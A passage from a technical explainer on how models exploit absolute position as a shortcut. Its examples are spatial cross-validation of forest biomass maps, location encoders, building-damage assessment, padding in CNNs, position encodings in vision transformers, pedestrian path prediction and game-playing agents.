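| Spatial, 44 clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the average | – | 82 |

A test with clusters or blocks has a weakness: a cell at the edge of a left-out cluster may still have training cells just across the border. The researchers therefore also used buffers, which control the distance exactly:

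1. Choose one cell as the test case.
2. Remove all training cells within a distance r of it.
3. Train a model on the remaining cells and predict the test cell.
4. Repeat for many test cells, then for larger values of r.

With 1,000 test cells and 16 distances from 0 to 150 km, this meant training the model 16,000 times. R² was 0.50 without a buffer, about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km. Removing nearby cells can also remove every example of a particular condition, such as a very wet climate, which would make the test harder for a different reason. To limit this, the researchers replaced any test cell whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data.

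A second model given only latitude and longitude did about as well as the main model at every buffer distance. The researchers also predicted each cell's coordinates from the 36 inputs, with a typical error of about 25 km, so the combination of climate, terrain and reflected light was enough to identify a cell's approximate location. Like the site-prediction test for hospitals, this result shows only that information about location was available to the main model. Together with the similar scores of the coordinates-only model, though, it is strong evidence that the main model was mostly interpolating between nearby cells.

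The same may be true of other maps. A published global map of nematode worms used 73 inputs and had an R² of 0.86 in a random test. Ploton and colleagues reached 0.80 on the same data with coordinates alone.

Analysts often check a model's errors for spatial patterns, but that check would have missed the problem because the biomass model's errors had none in the random test. Ecography's *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* explains that when the inputs vary smoothly across space, the model can use them to fit the spatial pattern, so none remains in the errors.

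### Filling gaps and predicting beyond them

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average accuracy over all its cells, and many cells may lie close to a measured plot. A test that removes every nearby plot measures accuracy only for remote cells, so it makes the whole map look less accurate than it is.

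They demonstrated this with a simulation, treating an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon, about 930 by 1,640 km, as the truth. They repeatedly drew 500 cells from the map as "plots", trained a random forest on them, and compared each test's error estimate with the real error over the whole map.

When the plots were spread over the region at random or on a regular grid, the random test was nearly unbiased. When they were clustered, it was too optimistic, because every test plot had close neighbours in the training data and most of the map did not. The two spatial tests were too pessimistic in all three arrangements, and the buffered test, with a radius of 350 km, was far too pessimistic.

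Wadoux and colleagues instead recommend measuring new test locations chosen at random from the whole mapped area. Some of these will be near training plots, but only as often as cells across the map are, so the accuracy estimate is unbiased regardless of autocorrelation. The drawback is the cost of sending crews to random points in a rainforest.

A rough calculation with the central African errors shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose half of a map's cells are close to plots and have a typical error of 56.5 tonnes, while the other half are remote and have an error of 82. These are root-mean-square errors, so the error for the whole map is

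√((56.5² + 82²) / 2) ≈ 70 tonnes

The random test would report 56.5 and a test with a wide buffer would report 82. Each is right for half the map.

The central African plots are clustered, with large unsampled areas between them. By Wadoux and colleagues' own reasoning, the random score of 0.53 is probably too high for a map of the whole region, and the spatial score of 0.14 may be too low. Their objection does not affect the comparison with the coordinates-only model. If the satellite and climate inputs do no better than coordinates, they add little, however accurate the map is. Ploton and colleagues claim only that the earlier biomass maps they criticise would be no better than direct interpolation between the measurements, not that the maps are wrong.

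*Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (2026) treats filling gaps and predicting beyond the plots as two ends of a scale. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer measure how far each cell of the planned map is from its nearest plot, then divide the plots so that the distances between test and training plots have about the same distribution. The resulting split resembles a random one if the plots are spread evenly, and a spatial one if large areas have no plots.

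They repeated the Amazon simulation with this method, which estimated the error well whether the plots were spread out, clustered or missing from some areas. When the map covered a region separate from the plots, every form of cross-validation, including spatial cross-validation, underestimated the error, because no way of dividing the existing plots can reproduce conditions that none of them has. The researchers therefore advise reporting accuracy only for places whose conditions resemble those in the training data.

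The purpose of the map also affects the choice of model. According to *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023), simpler models tend to do better beyond the sampled area. The gap between nearby and remote predictions in the central African data was also less obvious with linear models than with the random forest.

### Location encoders

Location can still be useful to a model if it is supplied in a better form than two raw numbers. Klemmer, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *SatCLIP*, trained a location encoder, a small network that turns latitude and longitude into a list of 256 numbers. A second network turns a satellite image into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the image shows that location and dissimilar when it shows another. The encoder's output therefore reflects what a place looks like from above, and is similar for the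 Congo Basin and the Amazon.

The researchers then trained small models for several tasks, using either raw coordinates or the encoder's output. In one test, the training data came from the same regions as the test data. In the others, the models received no labelled examples from Asia or from Africa. The first number in each pair is for raw coordinates and the second for the encoder. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average, and a negative one is worse:

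| Task | Regions seen | Asia unseen | Africa unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature (R²) | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.75 | −27.4 → −4.7 |
| Elevation (R²) | 0.25 → 0.83 | −0.16 → 0.46 | −2.4 → −1.8 |
| Population density (R²) | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.03 → 0.42 | −0.50 → 0.17 |
| Type of ecosystem (% right) | 83.6 → 92.2 | 6.2 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 35.7 |
| Species in a photograph (% right) | 60.8 → 65.7 | 21.1 → 19.6 | 10.0 → 9.5 |

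In familiar regions, the encoder helped on every task here. On unseen continents, it usually beat raw coordinates but was often still not useful. For temperature and elevation in Africa, it did worse than predicting the average. The temperature scores for raw coordinates also varied enormously between training runs on the unseen continents. For species, where the models also received the photograph, the encoder did slightly worse than raw coordinates on both unseen continents.

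Asia and Africa were also "unseen" only in the sense that their labels were missing. The encoder had trained on satellite images from all over the world, including those two continents. It has an advantage because it replaces a position with a description of conditions there, much as height above the nearest river was more useful for predicting floods than distance from home.

### Using location to choose between models

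Another approach uses location to decide how much weight to give to what a model learned in each region. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, call their version D3G. Its network has shared early layers and a separate final part, or head, for each training region. For a new region, it averages the heads' predictions:

prediction = Σ a_d f_d(x) / Σ a_d

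Here f_d(x) is the prediction of the head for region d, and a_d is how closely that region is related to the new one. a_d combines geographic proximity with a similarity learned during training. For example, Turkey borders Syria, but its housing looks more European, and training weakened the link between Turkey and Syria.

Using American weather data, the researchers trained models on the 24 northern states and predicted temperatures in the 24 southern ones. D3G reduced the squared error from 0.445 with ordinary training to 0.342. When the models were trained on the east and tested on the west, the error fell from 0.328 to 0.236. The ordinary model also received the location as an input, so the gain came from how D3G used it.

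The benefit was less certain for classifying land use in satellite images of 18 Asian countries. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 26.1% to 28.1%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs of ordinary training. Averaging the heads equally, without using geography, gave 26.9%.

Crasto (2025), in *Robustness to Geographic Distribution Shift Using Location Encoders*, combined D3G with a simple encoder that replaces latitude and longitude with their sines and cosines. This puts 179° east and 179° west close together, as they are on the globe. The figures are percentages of correct answers on a worldwide land-use task:

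| Method | Average | Worst continent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.1 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary training, with encoded coordinates as an extra input | 66.7 | 47.5 |
| D3G | 65.8 | 50.4 |
| D3G, with encoded coordinates | 66.1 | 53.8 |

Simply adding the coordinates made no difference, while using them to weight the heads raised accuracy on the worst continent by 6.2 points but lowered average accuracy by one point. Location also helped IRM and CORAL slightly when Crasto replaced the continents with groups of places that look alike from above. However, the training data included all the continents, so these results apply to a changed mix of familiar regions. On a second task, predicting household wealth, D3G with encoded coordinates did no better than ordinary training.

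### Judging a building by its street

Autocorrelation can mislead a model that receives no coordinates and covers only a few streets. After an earthquake or a storm, damaged buildings tend to stand next to other damaged buildings. A model that assesses damage from satellite images can therefore score well by using cues from the surrounding neighbourhood.

Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested nine models on xBD, a set of images taken before and after 19 disasters. The models gave the right damage level for 94–96% of buildings whose neighbours mostly had the same level. But they missed 32–50% of damaged buildings whose neighbours were mostly intact, and labelled 22–43% of intact buildings as damaged when most of their neighbours were damaged.

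Such buildings might simply be harder to judge, so the researchers moved buildings to new surroundings. They cut out each building with a narrow rim around it and pasted it, pixels unchanged, onto open ground in another scene, in both the "before" and "after" images. Each new site had at least four buildings within about 30 m, either all intact or all heavily damaged. They moved 500 buildings in each direction and reported results for seven of the models, leaving out floods.

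The models still recognized damage in only 11–23% of damaged buildings pasted among intact ones, and they classified 73–87% of intact buildings pasted among damaged ones as damaged. Visible edges from the pasting would not explain errors in both directions. Even when the researchers removed the building and left only its damaged surroundings, the models classified 56–89% of the empty sites as damaged.

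A model that received only the building and its rim still had enough information to recognise 90–91% of the damaged buildings after the move, and it called only 4–5% of the intact ones damaged. But it was less accurate overall, with a macro-F1 of 0.744 compared with 0.785 for a similar model that also received the surroundings. It also missed 38–46% of real isolated buildings that had been destroyed, so the neighbourhood is not the only reason models miss them. Such buildings are rare in the training data and may look different from buildings in a field of debris.

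Performance on the benchmark reflects little of this drawback, because only 3.6% of the buildings in its test set clearly differ from their neighbours. Excluding floods, 10% of the benchmark's damaged buildings stand in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

The researchers' remedy leaves the existing model unchanged and adds two others. The first receives only the building. The second also receives the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the researchers swapped these for the surroundings of another building from the same disaster, which made them less predictive of the damage level. They also trained this second model more often on buildings that differ from their neighbours. For each damage level, the system multiplies the three models' probabilities, then chooses the level with the largest product. For example,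 if there are only two levels and the existing model gives "damaged" a probability of 0.9, the building-only model 0.02 and the third model 0.4, the products are 0.007 for "damaged" and 0.059 for "intact". The system chooses "intact" because the building-only model gave "damaged" such a low probability.

With this approach, the models called 40–69% fewer intact buildings damaged when those buildings were moved to a damaged neighbourhood. On real buildings that differed from their neighbours, it removed only 8–18% of the errors, mostly by correcting false reports of damage. Average macro-F1 over the nine models rose slightly, from 0.803 to 0.815. Combining any three models tends to improve accuracy, so the researchers also tried adding two ordinary models. This raised overall accuracy about as much but barely helped with buildings that differed from their neighbours.

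For floods, the system uses the existing model alone. The labelling rules count water around a building as damage, so the correct label depends partly on the surroundings. Removing the surroundings lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters.

An earlier remedy was to retrain a model on images of intact scenes with damaged buildings pasted in. Guo and colleagues tested such a model. It found 88% of the pasted buildings but was no more accurate on real buildings that differed from their neighbours, probably because it had learned what the pasted images looked like.

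## Position inside the image: borders, padding and centred objects

A pixel's row and column are absolute coordinates, like latitude and longitude, and they can help predict a label in the same way. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, with the sky at the top. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes this centre bias in ImageNet and in two harder test sets for ImageNet models. A model that relies on the centre bias may miss an object near the edge. Most image networks don't receive the row and column as inputs, but they can often infer them from the image border.

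### How a border reveals position

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel underneath and adds the results. The weights are the same everywhere, so moving a pattern should move the filter's response without changing the response's size. If the network then keeps only the largest response in the whole image, the pattern's position should make no difference.

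At the border, part of the filter extends past the last pixel. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, which is called zero padding and keeps the output the same size as the input. The effect is visible in a single row of seven identical pixels, using a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 that adds each pixel to its two neighbours:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
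| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |

The end pixels differ from the rest after one layer, although the input was uniform. After two layers the difference reaches one pixel further in, and a deep network can carry it to the middle of the image.

A response can also disappear at the border. Suppose the filter has weights 0, 0, 1, which copy the value of each pixel's right-hand neighbour, and the row is black except for one pixel with the value 1. If that pixel is at the right end, the filter's largest response is 1. If it is at the left end, the 1 would fall one step outside the image, where the network calculates nothing, so the largest response is 0. A network that keeps only the largest response can therefore still distinguish the two ends.

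*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) tested whether a network could classify images only by the position of a patch. The same patch appeared at the top left in one class and at the bottom right in the other. A network with a single 5-by-5 filter, keeping only the filter's largest response, classified the images perfectly.

The researchers also placed small photographs in opposite corners of a black square and added wider and wider black borders around it. ResNet-18, a standard network, could still distinguish the corners when the added border was 128 pixels wide. In a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, every point is within 112 pixels of an edge. Filters trained on ImageNet revealed position further from the border than random filters did, so training on ordinary photographs seems to make networks better at detecting position.

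### A change of padding

A network that can detect position might not use it when a better cue is available. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with small black images containing a red block and a green block. The label depended on which block was on the left, but in the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and those with green on the left were always near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it.

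They compared four ways of handling the border. Full convolution extends the output beyond the image, so that every weight in the filter passes over every pixel. In the example with one bright pixel, it recovers the missing response to the left of the image, and the largest response is 1 at both ends. Circular padding fills the gap with pixels from the opposite side. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

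| Border handling | Same heights as in training | Heights reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Circular padding | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Full convolution | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Without padding or with zero padding, the networks' answers depended almost entirely on the blocks' height in the image. With full convolution, height made no difference, and the networks had to learn the order of the colours. Circular padding also removed the height cue, but it can place a block from one edge beside a block at the other, which creates false evidence about their order.

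The black background made this test easy for full convolution, because the zeros outside the image matched it. For the row of seven bright pixels, full convolution gives 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, so the ends still differ from the middle. Full convolution had a smaller effect on real photographs. When the researchers shifted test pictures diagonally, ResNet-18 gave the same answer for two different shifts 88.4% of the time with full convolution and 86.4% with zero padding. Layers that skip pixels to shrink the image probably cause some of the remaining inconsistency, since a separate correction for that also helped.

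Accuracy improved most on small datasets. With 50 training pictures per ImageNet class, full convolution raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the whole of ImageNet the two methods did about equally well. In matching small image patches, full convolution reduced the rate of false matches from 0.145 to 0.083 when training data were scarce. It also raised accuracy by 2–10 percentage points on two small collections of videos of human actions. In a small collection, the few examples of a class may happen to be in similar positions, and this becomes less likely as the collection grows. One larger network took 15% longer to train with full convolution.

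### Lesions in the middle

Zero padding and centred objects can together create a shortcut in medical imaging. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline skin lesions by labelling every pixel as lesion or background. Most lesions in ISIC2017, the public collection they used, are near the centre of the image, so the correct label for a pixel near the border is nearly always "background". The network's calculation for that pixel also includes padded zeros, so the network can learn to label pixels as background whenever it detects the zeros.

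The researchers trained one network on the original images and another on quarters of them, cutting each image into four and choosing one piece at random. This put many lesions near an edge or across it. They measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + true area)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. The researchers calculated the score separately for rings at different distances from the centre. For the network trained on the original images, the score fell with distance, and hardly any pixels at the very edge were labelled as lesion. The score of the network trained on quarters did not depend on distance. Quarters also show lesions at a larger scale, so the two networks' training differed in scale as well as position, but scale alone would not explain a decline towards the edge.

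Full convolution makes position harder for the network to detect. Random cropping keeps the padding but breaks the link between the border and the label, so the border no longer helps the network predict the label. Lin and colleagues prefer cropping to filling the border with copied or mirrored pixels, which would still look different from real skin. Random cropping is easy to add, but in a survey they cite, fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin lesions since 2014 had used it. Centred objects are common in medical collections, including scans of brain tumours, lung nodules and the prostate.

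Cropping to the object, as camera-trap systems do when they detect an animal before classifying it, also centres the object. This does no harm as long as the crops are equally well centred when the model is in use. But if the detector places its box badly, the object may end up in a part of the crop that the classifier has learned to treat as background. Randomly shifting the boxes during training should protect against this.

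The same study tested a more visible clue to an organ's location, the text and measuring marks that sonographers add to ultrasound images. Networks trained on marked images did worse when software removed the marks. The Dice score, here in percent, fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the fetal head and from 93.8 to 91.8 for the thigh bone. The removal might have damaged the images, so the researchers also used recordings in which a sonographer froze the picture and then added the marks. The average Dice score between the network's outlines of the head before and after the marks were added was 89.1, compared with 98.4 for a network trained on images without marks.

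### Tasks that need coordinates

Ordinary convolutional networks can be surprisingly bad at tasks that depend on absolute position. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained networks to take a pair of coordinates and light up the corresponding pixel on a 64-by-64 grid. The researchers held out a random fifth of the 3,136 possible positions for testing in one version, and a whole quarter of the grid in the other.

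Their solution, CoordConv, adds two channels to a layer's input. One contains each pixel's row number and the other its column number, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The filters then work as usual. If training sets the weights on these channels to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution, so the network can learn how much to use position.

| | Ordinary convolution | CoordConv |
|---|---|---|
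| Best accuracy, random positions held out | 86% | 100% |
| Accuracy, quarter of the grid held out | Almost 0% | 100% |
| Training time | Over an hour | 10–20 seconds |
| Adjustable numbers in the network | About 200,000 | 7,500 |

CoordConv worked in the unseen quarter because the task is the same everywhere in the image, which is to light up the pixel whose row and column match the input. Every row and column in that quarter also appeared in training, though never in the same combinations. In forest mapping, no such fixed rule connects latitude to the correct output. Absolute coordinates are therefore not shortcuts in themselves.

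CoordConv also helped on tasks where position is only part of the problem. With it, a network that locates handwritten digits drew boxes that overlapped the true ones 24% better. Kayhan and van Gemert, who removed position from their networks, likewise say that a network should use position when it really distinguishes the classes.

### Absolute and relative positions in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, often in a 14 by 14 grid, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each patch with information from the others. It compares a "query" from one patch with a "key" from another, and a higher score means more information passes between them. Attention ignores the order of the patches, so developers add a position encoding, without which the network would treat an image with its patches shuffled like the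 original.

An absolute encoding gives each place in the grid its own list of numbers and adds this to the patch once, at the start:

input = patch content + code for (row, column)

A relative encoding depends on the distance or offset between two patches. The most common one, rotary encoding, treats pairs of numbers in the query and key as points on a plane and rotates them. A query from column m is rotated by mθ and a key from column n by nθ, where θ is a fixed or learned angle. Position affects their comparison only through the difference, (m − n)θ, so patches in columns 3 and 5 have the same positional relation as patches in columns 9 and 11. Other pairs of numbers encode rows in the same way.

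Rotary encoding does not stop a network from learning absolute position, though. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained simple classifiers to predict a patch's row and column from the early layers of four rotary models. The classifiers were 95–100% accurate for patches at the edge and 14–56% accurate at the centre, compared with 7% for guessing. A patch at the left edge has no neighbours to its left, so relative positions are enough to identify it, even without padding.

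The same researchers tested whether models with absolute encodings use position to classify photographs. They found about 20 internal features in each model that indicated a patch's row or column, then exchanged these features between patches while leaving the image unchanged. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 24–31 percentage points. The models therefore need position, but they may not be using it as a shortcut, because position also helps a model combine the parts of an object.

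### Which models keep position

Training can matter more than the encoding. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO saw*, used simple linear models to predict a patch's position from the output of existing transformers. They used microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout, so the content should give little away. An R² of 0 again means no better than predicting the average:

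| Model | Trained with human-supplied labels or captions | Encoding | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | No | Absolute | 0.86 |
| DINOv3, small | No | Rotary | 0.97 |
| Masked autoencoder | No | Absolute | 0.79 |
| ImageNet classifier | Yes | Absolute | 0.07 |
| CLIP | Yes | Absolute | 0.12 |
| EVA02 | Yes | Rotary | 0.09 |

Models trained on unlabelled pictures kept far more information about position than the classifiers and captioning-based models, whichever encoding they used. The main exception was SAM, a model for outlining objects, which scored 0.77 despite training with labels. It started from a model trained without labels, and its task also requires information about where objects are.

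To remove the information, the researchers replaced the encodings in DINOv2 and DINOv3 with ALiBi, which simply lowers the attention score between patches that are further apart:

score = query · key − w × distance

The constant w sets how quickly attention weakens with distance. This version also measured distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, which removes the border. When the modified models were retrained to reproduce the original models' outputs, R² fell to −0.06 and −0.31. In a separate test with a single attention layer and random input, the model could learn to output each patch's coordinates with absolute or rotary encodings, but not with ALiBi.

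To label images of battery electrodes, a materials scientist may label a few pixels by hand and have a small classifier label the rest, using the transformer's output. With DINOv2, the classifier missed some materials in the centre or at the bottom of the image, but its labels were much more even with the ALiBi version. The researchers chose sparse, widely spread labels that made the problem severe, and say that more labels placed closer together can help the original models. On everyday photographs, the ALiBi version of DINOv2 did about as well as the original in standard tests of labelling each pixel, though it did less well with large objects. Information about position would still be useful for layered materials.

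### When position helps, and when a shortcut uses it

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that how useful position information is depends on the dataset. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in which a river or road can appear anywhere, a model with no position encoding beat one with an absolute encoding. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, removing the encoding greatly reduced accuracy. An SVHN image may show several digits but is labelled with the middle one, so a model has to know where the digits are.

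Rotary encoding did at least as well as absolute encoding on all five datasets tested. Accuracy rose from 90.7% to 93.4% on EuroSAT and from 94.9% to 97.3% on SVHN. The SVHN result is less surprising if rotary models can locate the centre from the borders. On brain-tumour scans, however, *VariViT* (2026) reports no significant advantage for relative encodings. These comparisons used test images with the same arrangement as the training images, so they show where position is useful but not what happens when objects move.

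Suhail and Sethi (2025) tested a positional shortcut in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* by adding a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training picture, in a different place for each class. Across four datasets, the trained models were almost perfectly accurate on pictures with the square and much less accurate on pictures without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Fully connected networks, which have a separate weight for every pixel, were in between. Higher learning rates, meaning larger adjustments at each training step, made all three rely on the square more.

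This ranking may not apply to large pretrained models, and position encodings may not be the reason for it. In another version of the study, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025) found that transformers without position encodings relied especially heavily on the shortcut and almost entirely ignored the rest of the picture. In this version, both the square's position and its brightness varied with the class, and a transformer can detect brightness without knowing where the square is.

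Transformers trained without position encodings also lost a larger share of their accuracy than those trained with them when pictures were blurred or heavily compressed, Mannes (2026) reports in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*. Absolute and rotary encodings gave broadly similar protection, though rotary models lost the least under compression. Encodings gave little protection when Mannes shuffled the patches at every training step, so that a given code no longer stood for a fixed place in the picture.

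## Walking paths and game agents: coordinates measured from the mover

A model that predicts where a pedestrian will walk can measure positions from that pedestrian, and a model that plays a video game can measure them from its own character. Neither model then receives the mover's absolute position, but both may still receive the direction of movement. The pedestrian model may still learn "people walk east", even though it can't learn "people turn at this corner", and the game model may learn "run right".

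### A path of four steps

Suppose a person in a training street takes three one-metre steps east and then one step north, through a shop door. Measured from a corner of the camera's view, the path is

(10, 2) → (11, 2) → (12, 2) → (13, 2) → (13, 3)

The same path as offsets, meaning the change from each position to the next, is

(1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1)

A network has to predict the last step of a walking path from the earlier ones. If it receives positions, and many people turn north at (13, 2) to use a door, it can learn to predict a north turn at those coordinates. In another street, the same coordinates may be in front of a solid wall.

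If the network receives offsets, its input is (1, 0) three times, the same as for anyone else walking east at that speed, so it can't learn where the door is. It will probably predict another step east, which is wrong for this shopper but reasonable for most people in most streets.

Offsets still depend on the direction of travel, though. Someone walking three steps north produces the offset (0, 1) three times, and a network trained only on east–west streets has no examples of that offset. Developers can rotate every path so that it starts in the same direction, or rotate the training paths at random.

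### Offsets against positions

*An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark* (Becker, Hug and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of input on recordings of people walking on campuses and shopping streets. Each model received eight positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and predicted the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. The score averages two errors: the mean distance from the true path over all 12 steps, and the distance at the last step.

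A simple linear network predicted walking paths with an error of 1.041 m using positions and 0.896 m using offsets. Extending the person's path in a straight line gave an error of 0.894 m, so even with offsets the network was only about as accurate as a method that needs no training.

Offsets did not guarantee a good result either. A nonlinear version of the same network also used offsets, and its error was 2.103 m. The researchers' best network, RED, had an error of 0.797 m. It used offsets too, but it learned from smoothed paths and predicted all 12 steps at once, so offsets alone don't explain its result.

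Becker and colleagues point out that some test paths lay outside the range of coordinates in the training data, where a network's output can be almost arbitrary. The network that received positions may therefore have made errors in new places without having memorised any street from the old ones.

### Assuming that people keep walking

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested an even simpler rule, the constant-velocity model, which repeats a person's most recent offset 12 times. They compared it with neural networks on five scenes containing 1,950 pedestrians, training the networks on four scenes and testing them on the fifth.

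The constant-velocity model's average error over the predicted path was 0.39 m, compared with 0.44 m for RED and 0.45 m for another leading network. Almost all of its lead over RED came from one scene, outside a hotel, where its error was 0.27 m and RED's was 0.47 m. In the other four scenes, the two methods' errors were within 0.02 m of each other.

Two other networks produced 20 possible paths for each person, and the test counted only the best one. So that the constant-velocity model could compete, the researchers added random changes of direction to it. Its average error was then 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for the better network, although that network had a lower error on three of the five scenes.

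The hotel scene was unusual because most people walked up or down the camera's view. In the other scenes, most walked across it. To test whether the networks had learned the usual direction, the researchers trained RED in three ways. It always predicted offsets, so only the training input changed:

| Method | Error at the hotel (m) | Average error, five scenes (m) |
|---|---|---|
| RED with positions | 1.59 | 0.79 |
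| RED with offsets | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| RED with offsets and random rotation | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Constant velocity | 0.27 | 0.39 |

A simpler network showed nearly the same pattern. Switching to offsets gave most of the improvement, but Becker and colleagues suggest that some of it may come from avoiding unfamiliar coordinates. The further improvement from rotation is better evidence that the network had learned the walking directions in the training scenes. This improvement was largest at the hotel, where people walked in a different direction.

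Even with rotation, the networks did no better than the constant-velocity model, perhaps because they had little to learn from besides the latest offset. When Schöller and colleagues gave them only that offset instead of the full history, the errors stayed about the same. Giving them the true future positions of the 12 nearest people didn't help either.

Training can also fail to find a good rule that the network could represent. *Enhancing Trajectory Prediction using Sparse Outputs* (2021) points out that a person could easily choose weights that make a small network continue a path in a straight line, yet trained networks often do worse than a straight line. A network that does worse than the constant-velocity model therefore hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut.

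### What offsets leave out

Offsets were already common in path prediction by 2020. *AMENet* (2020) uses them because they don't depend on the particular space. It also rotates the training paths at random, turning everyone present at the same time by the same angle so that people keep their positions relative to one another. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), which plans routes for robots among people, still applies constant velocity to pedestrians on straight paths.

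Small errors in offsets add up. If a network predicts each step 5 cm too far to the left, its path will be 60 cm off after 12 steps. *TRiPOD* (2021), which predicts body poses as well as paths, got its best results by supplying both offsets and absolute positions. RED instead measures all 12 predicted positions from the last observed one, so an error at one step doesn't shift the later steps.

The more serious loss is that offsets leave out the street itself, including its kerbs, crossings and doors. Becker and colleagues show a person who walks straight towards a junction and then turns left. Nothing in the earlier movement indicates the turn, and the person could equally have turned right.

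Knowledge of a particular place can be very useful there. *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points* (2020) describes a model built from the points where people tend to change direction. Its predictions included the person's actual destination 95% of the time, compared with 39% for a constant-velocity model. The comparison favours the transition-point model because it could list several destinations, and it doesn't test the model in a new place. Still, it is reasonable for a model to use absolute positions if its camera will always watch the same junction, just as a map can use coordinates to fill gaps between measured plots.

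A model that has to work on many streets can also be given the street layout in relative coordinates. Prediction systems for self-driving cars commonly measure the positions of lanes and crossings relative to the road user whose path they are predicting. "There is a crossing 3 m ahead" means much the same in any town, unlike "there is a crossing at (13, 2)". This approach requires an accurate map or a reliable way of detecting the crossing.

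### Putting the player in the centre

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Many game-playing agents receive a picture of the whole board, and their own character may be anywhere in it. The agent has to find its character before it can work out whether a key is to the character's left or right.

In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tried three changes to the picture. Centring shifts the board so the character is always in the middle. Rotation turns the board so the character always faces up, and the program converts the agent's chosen direction back before making the move. Cropping shows only the area near the character, so it always includes centring.

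They tested these changes on four games. In Zelda, the character has to find a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies. Simple Zelda has no enemies or walls, and the key and door were always to the left of the starting point in training and to the right in testing. Boulderdash and Solarfox involve collecting diamonds among moving dangers. Apart from Simple Zelda, each game had only five training levels. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that the agents won:

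| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Boulderdash | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.0 |
| Rotated | 70.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Centred | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 86.1 |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 90.7 |
| All three | 62.9 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 86.4 |

Centring barely helped in Simple Zelda because the shortcut was to move in a fixed direction, and going left works equally well whether the character is in the middle of the picture or near an edge. Rotation helped because the character started each game facing a random direction, so the key was no longer always on the same side of the picture.

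The best view depends on the game. In Solarfox, where the character has to avoid bullets and the edges of the board, centring mattered most. Rotation alone made the game hard to learn even on the training levels, where wins fell from 87.7% to 29.5%.

The Zelda agents needed all three changes, and even then they won 65.7% of training levels but only 22.0% of new ones. Cropping probably helped because the small area around the character looks similar in many levels, while the full layouts differ. But cropping also hides anything far away, which would matter in a game where the character has to stop a distant enemy in time.

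In early trials, agents kept going left in Simple Zelda even when the view was centred, cropped and rotated. The picture of the character turned with the board, and the researchers concluded that the agents were using it to work out the board's original direction, which rotation was meant to hide. A model can work out a forest plot's location from its climate in much the same way. The researchers replaced the character with a plain square, which improved results on new levels in every experiment. The table shows results with the square.

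Developers can also change the network instead of the picture. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) took a standard network for game-playing agents and averaged each feature over the whole image before the final layers. This makes the features depend less on where things are. Across the 16 games of Procgen, a collection with automatically generated levels, the largest version of their network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest version of the standard network, with 35% fewer parameters.

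The improvement was greatest in games where the view does not follow the agent, as expected if the standard network had been relying on absolute position. Having fewer weights could also explain the improvement, so the researchers tested a network with an equally small final section that was still sensitive to position. It did substantially worse than the networks that used averaging.

### CoinRun

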